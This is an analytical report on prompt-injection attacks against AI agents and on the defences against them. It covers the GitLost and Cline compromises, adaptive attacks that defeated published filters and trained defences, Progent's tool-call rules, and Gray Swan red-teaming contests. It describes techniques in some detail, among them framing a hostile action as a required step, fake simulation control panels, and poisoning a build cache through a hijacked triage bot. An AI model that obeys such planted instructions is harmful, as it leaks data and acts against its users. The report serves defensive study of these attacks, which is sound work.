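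Confidentiality labels could have stopped the leak even with the broader token, as they stopped a similar one in Microsoft's demonstration of FIDES. GitHub Next acknowledged that Agentic Workflows tracked which data came from private repositories but did not yet use this information to prevent leaks.

Code can block the route GitLost used to move private data to public places. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that, according to the researchers, no code change could fix the flaw, which may be true of the model's tendency to follow instructions. GitHub's October specification restricts such transfers by default, and in strict mode the compiler rejects any workflow that switches the restrictions off. On 12 July, six days after Levi's article, *feat* added a way to switch them off, so at least part of this protection had been designed by then. GitHub doesn't appear to have published a test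 of these restrictions against GitLost.

### What the logs record

Agentic Workflows records activity at each boundary. The firewall logs the sites the agent contacts, the API proxy logs details of its requests to the model, and the gateway logs its tool calls. When the integrity filter removes an item, the log includes the name of the item's author and the reason for the removal. GitHub also saves the prompt, the agent's requests and any code changes. The specification requires everything the workflow creates to link to the run that created it.

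An investigator looking into a leak like GitLost could follow the link from the public comment to the run, find the tool call that fetched the private file, and look in the prompt for the instruction that caused it. The firewall's log would show whether the agent had also contacted other sites. Since the firewall and gateway run outside the agent's container, a hijacked agent shouldn't be able to stop them from recording what it does.

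The logs can leak data too, because anyone who can read a public repository can read its Actions logs. GitHub replaces known secrets in the saved files with their first three characters followed by asterisks. However, it searches only for exact matches, so it would miss a password that the agent had encoded.

### Chrome's action reviewer and site limits

In the design Google described in December 2025 for Chrome's browsing agent, a planning model proposes an action, such as clicking a button, and a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives information about the proposed action but no unfiltered page content, so a hostile page can't pass instructions to it directly. It can veto the action and send feedback to the planning model. GitHub's detector is easier to influence because it reads the agent's full output, but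 it needs that text to look for secrets and malicious code. A reviewer that received only the proposed action, posting a comment on the right issue, would probably have approved the GitLost comment.

Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. The agent may read some of them, and may click and type only on a smaller set. A gating function that doesn't read untrusted page content must approve each site before Chrome adds it. These limits restrict where a hijacked agent can send data, much as GitHub's firewall does, but the agent can still do harm on a site where it is allowed to act. Chrome asks the user to confirm sensitive steps such as payments.

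## Published defences tested by attackers who adapt

GitHub's detection job relies on a model to recognise hostile text, but an attacker can keep revising that text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks that adapted to each defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. Under adaptive attack, most of those rates rose above 90%.

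### Four kinds of attack

The attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a hostile text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to propose a better text. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to work out which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that work.
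- Search keeps a pool of promising texts and has a language model rewrite them, with up to 800 tries per case.
- Human attackers wrote their own texts in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work and used the benchmarks from the original papers. The percentages therefore show whether a defence can be broken, but they aren't a ranking of the twelve.

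### What happened to each type of defence

Prompting defences change only the text around the untrusted content. Spotlighting marks that content, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the search attack succeeded over 95% of the time. Many successful attacks presented the attacker's action as a step that had to come before the user's task. Repeating the task doesn't help, because the hostile step looks like part of the task. RPO, an optimised prompt meant to stop jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time.

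Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. StruQ, which trains a model to obey only the part of its input reserved for the user's request, failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions in data. Its reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, also failed every time.

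Four of the defences were classifiers that filter out injections. The search attack got past three of them (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) in at least 90% of cases, and past PIGuard in 71%. The attacker received each filter's confidence score, which an outsider attacking a live service would not normally have.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. The attackers bypassed it every time. MELON runs the agent again with a dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call both times. On Llama, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the design and could write text that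 didn't trigger the tool call in the second run.

This table gives the results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Utility | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75.3% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73.2% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% |
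| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting barely reduced even the static attacks here. The 1% figure comes from running spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which already resisted those attacks. PIGuard held up best, but it reduced the agent's utility by almost half. GPT-5 Mini was the hardest model to attack, though attacks still succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not try one.

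Human contestants did better than the automated search attack. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best single contestant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs because most of the attacks would have failed automatically against a fixed plan. Their results are therefore strong evidence against in-band defences but little evidence either way about out-of-band ones.

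### Whether layers fail independently

How much protection layered defences add depends on whether they miss the same attacks. The usual argument for combining defences multiplies their failure rates, which assumes that the failures are independent. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks get through all three under that assumption, but 10% get through if all three miss the same ones.

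An attacker who adapts can raise the chance of passing each filter. If that chance is 90%, three independent filters let through 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of attacks. Independence then hardly matters, because each filter stops only 10% of attacks and the three together can stop at most 30%, even if no two stop the same attack.

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defences one at a time, so their headline figures don't measure a stack. They do say that their attacks got past several filters combined, but give no figures. Their detailed results also contain a two-layer test, because they ran each filter both on ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and on MetaSecAlign, the hardened version of the same model:

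| Filter | Static, ordinary model | Static, hardened model | Adaptive, ordinary model | Adaptive, hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 31% | 6% | 94% | 94% |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 4% | 99% | 95% |
| Model Armor | 33% | 4% | 82% | 82% |
| PIGuard | 1% | 0% | 61% | 64% |

The hardened model barely changed the success rate of the adaptive attack, although it looks like an excellent second layer against static attacks. It did slow the attacker down. With the first three filters, the median number of tries before a success rose from 22 to between 53 and 70, and with PIGuard it rose from 45 to 93. That helps somewhat if the operator watches for failed attempts, as David C advises.

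### Stacks tested in 2026

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, tested stacks directly. They ran 66 configurations on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from no defence to four layers, and then wrote attacks tailored to three of the stacks. The components of those three were:

- delimiters, which mark where outside text begins and ends;
- a tool filter, which picks the tools that the user's request needs and removes the rest;
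- TaskShield, which checks each proposed tool call against the request;
- CommandSans and PromptArmor, which clean suspicious text out of tool results;
- spotlighting.

| Stack | Utility | Fixed attacks | Tailored attacks | Same tailored attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | – | – |
| Delimiters, tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| TaskShield, CommandSans | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11% | 44% |
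| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield, CommandSans | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% | 14% |

Four layers of defence did no better than two against tailored attacks. The four-layer agent had a perfect score against fixed attacks, but it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks.

An attacker might do better than the 8% to 11%. The tailored texts were fairly weak, since two of the three sets succeeded less than 20% of the time with no defence. Chen and colleagues also ran an automated search, which broke each stack at least once, but it had only five tries per task.

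Chen and colleagues' most useful finding may be that interactions between the defences caused 30 of the four-layer stack's 38 failed tasks. In one task with spotlighting and CommandSans, spotlighting added its marker to the file number 3, and the agent then asked for a file that didn't exist. In another, the agent had to copy the title "Help me". CommandSans normally skips such short text, but the markers made it long enough to check. CommandSans removed "Help" as a command, and the agent wrote "me". Preserving the record of where cleaned text had come from raised the four-layer stack's utility from 5% to 35%, and no fixed attacks succeeded.

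Combining different kinds of defence seems to work better than repeating one kind. Pairs that combined a text defence with a limit or check on tool calls had an average attack success rate of 1.7%, compared with 7.1% for pairs of text defences. The attacks were fixed, so the gap might not hold against attackers who adapt.

Two smaller studies also find some value in layers. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers tried to extract secrets from a model. Stacked defences that relied on the model still leaked, but the worst leak in 5,000 attacks scored 0.10 for severity, compared with at least 0.9 for each of those defences alone. Filtering the output in code was far more reliable. Prompt sandwiching leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277, so a short test can make a defence look much better than it is. *A Layered Input-Output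 Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points once attackers could retry. The layered defence still had the lowest rate, mostly because it also checked the model's output.

### Progent's rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an out-of-band defence that developers can add to an existing agent. Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

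In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice called "TODOs for the week":

1. The policy model reads the request and allows one call, a search for emails with that sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The policy model proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail, look up the Slack account and post a message. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
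3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The policy model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

The rules at the end are roughly:

```
allow search_emails  if sender = "alice@gmail.com"
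                     and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow read_emails    if recent = 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg if to = "alice"
```

The hostile email might cause the policy model to propose a rule that allows sending mail. To catch this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that can decide whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. The solver checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If so, the change needs approval, regardless of why the model proposed it.

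This guarantees that the agent never gains permissions silently, but whoever approves a change could still misjudge it, and in step 2 an outside email is a legitimate reason to widen the policy. The rules also don't restrict the text of the Slack message, so a hostile email could still distort the summary.

Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o and kept utility about the same. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every change that widened a policy, to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

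Adding Progent to models that were already resistant cut attack success from 4.8% to 0.3% on MetaSecAlign and from 6.8% to 0.5% on Claude Sonnet 4. This is close to what independent layers would give. On GPT-4o, Progent let through about 2.5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which would predict 0.12% on MetaSecAlign, and the difference between 0.12% and 0.3% amounts to very few attacks. However, the attacks were fixed rather than adapted to the defences, and fixed attacks also made the hardened model look like a good second layer for filters.

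### Adaptive attacks on Progent

The obvious target is the policy model, because it reads outside text. Shi and colleagues attacked it themselves and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the exercise with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy model. Their adaptive text presented the attacker's action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised. They used eight user tasks from each of three workplaces and ran everything three times:

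| Workplace | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The small model did not follow the injections in the office suite even when it had no defence, so that suite adds nothing to the comparison. The means without the office suite are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

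Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its reassuring wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain why it did worse than the standard attack on the Slack tasks. It did better than the standard attack on the banking tasks. They dismiss that rise as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation of either figure. They tried only one attack template and did not test attacks limited to tools that the policy already allowed. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle.

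Progent impaired the agent's performance much more than in the original tests. Utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test. Its software revises an injection six times, guided only by each version's success rate. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this raised attack success against PIGuard from 0% to 28%. Attack success reached 7.7% against Progent, compared with 52.4% against the undefended agent. Of the five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attack, only Progent was not weakened by adaptation. These results suggest that rules on tool calls are much harder to beat than filters, although nobody has yet put nearly as much effort into attacking Progent as Nasr and colleagues put into attacking the in-band defences.

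Ma and colleagues also found that attacks against PIGuard succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and its details, but in 54.2% when the user had left the action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. An injection in that document can look like one more item on the list. Attacks against Progent succeeded in at most 11% of cases for every kind of request. On many of the open-ended tasks, though, Progent's policy allowed the agent only to read, so the agent could not carry out the document's legitimate instructions either.

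### Harder tasks in AgentDyn

Open-ended tasks like these are rare in AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks that all require it. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page telling the agent to log in first. A defence that blocks every outside instruction will therefore fail. These are the results with GPT-4o, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model:

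| Defence | Utility, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| MetaSecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Protect AI and PIGuard blocked the helpful instructions along with the hostile ones. The tool filter, which is part of the best pair in Chen and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, nearly disabled the agent here by removing tools it later needed. Progent's policy model struggled to write accurate rules for a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25.0% of tasks, but the undefended agent completed 51.7%. CaMeL, which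 fixes its program in advance, completed no tasks with any of the models tested.

MetaSecAlign appears to offer the best balance, but Li and colleagues used only AgentDojo's fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues broke the same model in 96% of cases. The test also put strict designs at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, which is how a strict design would normally get past a blocked step. Several members of Li's team also helped design DRIFT, which did best of the four defences that restrict an agent's actions. DRIFT plans in advance but can revise its limits.

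### Building provenance into the model

Another approach is to give the model a provenance label for every token, showing where it came from. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) does this by modifying the transformer, the standard design for language models. The application gives each token one of four labels: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user's words and other permitted text, and 3 for untrusted text. Unlike spotlighting's markers, these labels are passed to the model separately from the text, so nothing the attacker writes can change them.

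The labels act on attention, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For tokens i and j, the model computes a score from two lists of numbers, qᵢ and kⱼ, each of length d. Zhang and colleagues add a term B that depends only on the labels rᵢ and rⱼ:

score = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

B starts at −δ, a large negative number, when a token from group 1 or 2 attends to a token from group 3, and at zero otherwise. Training then adjusts B. The model turns scores into weights by taking exponentials, so subtracting δ from an untrusted token's score multiplies its weight, relative to the others, by e^(−δ). If δ were 10, that factor would be about 0.00005.

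They added this to four existing models of up to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them. On three of the models, attack success was at most 0.03% on three sets of attacks unlike those used in training. On Llama 3 8B, setting B back to zero raised attack success to between 68% and 90%, so most of the protection comes from B.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on Llama 3 8B, with full access to its weights. The success rate fell from 50.7% to 1.4% for one attack and from 48.4% to 1.6% for the other. Giving attackers that much access makes the test demanding, but both attacks were automated and optimised against the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable against language models, and got their best results from search, reinforcement learning and human attackers. Zhang and colleagues tried none of those, and they didn't test an agent with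 tools.

More seriously, the design suppresses all untrusted text, including the parts the user needs. A mail assistant that put incoming email in group 3 would have trouble summarising it. The utility test did not measure this, because it used ordinary user prompts without untrusted documents. In the training data and the matching test set, Zhang and colleagues put only the injected sentence in group 3 and the document around it in group 2, but an application that could already identify the injected sentence could delete it. FIDES had a similar advantage on AgentDojo, where its labels matched the attacks.

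## Red-teaming competitions and repeated attacks on deployed models

Human contestants in Nasr and colleagues' study found attacks that the automated search missed. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs much larger contests in which members of the public attack leading models for prize money. The UK government's AI Security Institute sponsors these contests alongside laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic.

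### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants tried to make agents with simulated tools break their own rules. In one scenario, a shopping agent had been told that its user was 14, and the contestant had to get it to buy a gun. Contestants could attack directly, by typing to the agent, or indirectly, by planting text in data that the agent read, such as a log entry.

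*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, which allowed only indirect attacks. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the contestant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Most scenarios, like this one, required the agent's final reply to hide the attack, because users tend to read only that reply.

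| | 2025 agent challenge | Indirect-injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The models, scenarios and rules all differed, so the similar rates in the last row don't show that models' resistance to attack stayed the same. Zou and colleagues themselves report a higher overall rate of 12.7%, apparently because they divide by user sessions, which can each contain several attempts. By their measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct attacks 4.2%.

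In the second competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke Gemini in every scenario that counted towards the results and Opus in 13 of 37. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on Kimi succeeded 4.8% of the time. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models in over 41,000 attacked runs, also found that greater capability alone does not make a model robust.

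The rules favoured the attackers. Contestants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which tool call they had to cause, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. This bound is reasonable for attackers who know less than the contestants did, but a more skilful attacker could still exceed it.

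### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them on the others. On Opus 4.5, 2.5% worked, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weights model from Alibaba. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen worked on Opus.

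Some of this transfer may come from contestants adapting a trick from one model to the next. But Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, and also that models from the same developer tend to have similar weaknesses. An attacker who beats the strongest model therefore has a good chance against the rest. It also follows that a red team may learn little about a strong model by practising on a weak one.

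Shared weaknesses also make one model a less reliable check on another. GitHub's threat-detection job uses the agent's own AI engine by default, and this is a reason to choose an engine from another developer instead.

### One attempt, ten attempts and a hundred

An attacker can usually try more than once. In the best-known figures on repeated attempts, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. That model was released in late 2025 and has since been replaced several times.

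Sources disagree about what the test involved. Narisetty and colleagues say the figures come from coding tasks, and VentureBeat also labels the first figure as coding. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The contents list of Anthropic's report on the model places Gray Swan's benchmark under tool use, with a separate heading for coding. Zou and colleagues also reported results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on the benchmark they built from the 2025 challenge, so tool use seems more likely.

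If attempts were independent and each had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported figure is slightly lower at ten attempts and far lower at a hundred.

One explanation is that some cases are much easier to break than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance in 63% of cases and no chance in the remaining 37%. This simple model comes very close to all three figures:

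| Attempts | Reported | Same chance in every case | 7.5% chance in 63% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The fit doesn't prove the model is right. The attempts may also have been similar to each other, so a case that survived ten was likely to survive ninety more of the same kind. Either way, the rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. An operator also needs to know which tasks break, since a 4.7% average may include a few that break almost every time.

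The figures can't distinguish cases that no attack would break from cases that would break after 10,000 attempts, so they don't fully support Narisetty and colleagues' description of a failure probability that climbs "toward certainty under repetition".

Successes were similarly uneven in the indirect-injection competition. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, with a success rate of 0.5%. If they had spread these attempts evenly over 37 equally hard scenarios, they should have broken about 30, but they broke 13. On every model, though, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of working attacks.

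Chance also helps an attacker who resends the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed the second time, so an email that fails once might likewise succeed when sent again.

### Figures for the models of late 2026

Laboratories publish some of their results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test of indirect injection succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rates for two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were 2.6% and 2.8%. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

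Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model's results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

These figures suggest progress since Opus 4.5, although the tests differ and the figures cover only up to 15 attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) gave attackers far more. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust target in the study. As a target, it resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. Attacks worked better when the attacker could read the target's reasoning. An older public attack tool broke only 2 of 80 scenarios, so a vendor that tested with such a tool would have overestimated its product's security.

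Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows the same contrast for one open-weights model, Beam. A fixed attack succeeded in 3.1% of runs on Reflection's version of AgentDojo and 3.6% on its version of AgentDyn. A short warning in the prompt cut these rates to 0.3% and zero. Gray Swan then tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Across injection and three other types of attack, individual attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Shade's injection attacker had trained against Claude models, so it may have been less effective against Beam than it could have been.

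Buyers can't easily compare vendors. In early 2026, VentureBeat found that only one of the three developers it compared had published success rates for different numbers of attempts. To make such rates useful, developers would need to state the number of attempts, the type of attacker, and whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. For example, Opus 4.5's results in the competition could be accurately reported as a success rate of 0.5% by attempt or 35% by scenario.

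### When a larger collection is the same attack reworded

Red teams often report how many successful attacks they found. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a November study that questions this measure. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks with a small model, Qwen3-4B. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had met in training:

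| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst attack success after retraining | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The tool that found more attacks thus produced the weaker defence. The researchers believe this is partly because the tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it on other tasks. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool had satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

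The evidence is suggestive but limited. The last row of the table compares 19 hijacked tasks with 11, out of 40 that the researchers chose because simple attacks already worked on them. Chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The two collections also came from different tools, so something other than repetition may explain the result. The study found that the larger collection gave less protection than the smaller one, but not that it made the model easier to hijack than no training.

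Contest totals can also include many near-copies of one attack. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one contestant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, which led it to treat the attacker's text as privileged instructions. The finding is important, but all 63 attacks exploited the same weakness.

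The November researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for using a new one. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether that action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% compared with 61.86%), so it hadn't simply learned to stop whenever something looked suspicious.

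*AutoPI* (2026) recommends that red teams report which techniques their successful attacks cover, with separate results for each. This is harder to inflate than a count of successful attacks, because changing an attack's capitalization doesn't create a new technique. But someone has to list the techniques first, so an unknown kind of attack might not fit any category. *PISmith* (2026) reports that more diverse training data also helped its attack tool, raising its single-attempt success rate from 87% to 99% against a small model trained to resist injections.

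### Returning attacks to the product

Laboratories use automated red teaming to improve products as well as to measure them. OpenAI uses an attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, to find injections that work against the agent in its Atlas browser, then trains the agent to resist them. This lets the company find some attacks before criminals do, and it can repeat the process against the updated agent. OpenAI still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues).

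In *SecPO* (2026), such training made successful attacks on the open model Qwen3.6-27B about ten times rarer. The attacks that still succeeded took an average of 227 queries, up from 109, and cost $34.90 each, up from $5.92. The higher cost could make mass attacks on ordinary users unprofitable, but $35 is very little to someone who hopes to redirect a company's payments.

Many of the remaining attacks presented the attacker's action as a necessary part of the user's task, an approach that also beat prompt sandwiching. In one example, a project's README file included an unrelated requirement to write some code, and the agent wrote and ran code that used MD5, a weak hash function (a method of reducing data to a short fingerprint). In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also finished the user's task, so a user who checked only for that would have noticed nothing wrong.

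Developers can use a successful attack to retrain the model or to find and add a missing policy check, such as a limit on where the agent may send data.

### What a result of zero means

One successful attack shows that a flaw exists, at least under the test conditions, but failing to find an attack doesn't show that there are no flaws. Reflection's report makes this point about its own findings of zero successes, which cover one fixed attack in one set of simulated tasks.

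Even on favourable assumptions, an agent that withstands every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. Suppose the 129 browser scenarios in the Opus 5 test were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, and the attacker used in the test can break a share q of all such situations. The chance of finding no break in the sample is (1 − q)¹²⁹, which is 5% when q is about 2.3%. The result is therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about one breakable situation in 43. Real attackers also don't choose situations at random, and they may use methods the testers didn't think of.

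Test results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the attacker matters. VentureBeat reports that automated attacks on the model's computer use had a 0% success rate even after 200 attempts. In Gray Swan's competition, human contestants succeeded in 1.1% of their attempts when the model was operating a computer, compared with 0.6% when it used ordinary tools. The scenarios and settings differed, so the automated and human results don't contradict each other, but the automated result would have been a poor reason to think that computer use was safe.

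## The Cline compromise: detection, key revocation and recovery

Finding an attack helps only if someone acts on the finding. On 1 January 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan reported a serious prompt injection flaw to the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installs, and got no answer. On 17 February someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes the flaw and Khan's attempts to report it, and Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives the company's account.

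### From a public issue to the publishing keys

On 21 December 2025 Cline added a triage bot to its GitHub repository. The bot ran Claude on every new issue and put the issue's title directly into the prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the bot could run shell commands. Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository by planting an instruction in an issue title, and Claude followed it every time.

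The bot's GitHub token could not change Cline's code, but a hijacked bot could still plant malicious components in the build cache, a store of downloaded components that GitHub Actions jobs reuse to save time. The job that published Cline's nightly test versions shared this cache and would later load the planted components. A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but it can push old entries out by filling the cache with junk. GitHub had made this faster in November 2025, when it began deleting old entries as soon as a cache passed 10 GB instead of once a day.

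The nightly job held the keys for publishing to npm and two editor extension stores. Those keys also worked for ordinary releases, because Cline published nightly and ordinary versions under the same identities.

The bot could still have sorted issues without a shell, and it would have been much harder to reach the cache through an injection. GitHub Agentic Workflows also stops the agent from posting its own comments. Khan also advised Cline to keep caches out of any job that holds publishing keys, and to publish nightly versions as a separate package with its own keys. Separate keys would not have prevented the theft, but the thief could have reached only people who had chosen nightly versions.

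This route is likely but unproven. Khan found signs that someone had poisoned the cache, but he couldn't confirm that they got in through the bot. Cline explains the route but doesn't identify a hostile issue. The Hacker News (2026) reported the route as fact, which goes beyond the published evidence.

### From private report to public notice

Most of the dates below come from Khan and Cline. The times on 17 February also come from OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, and Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026), an account from the security company StepSecurity.

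| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage bot |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private form and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries a Cline developer, the chief executive and the security address, and receives only a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
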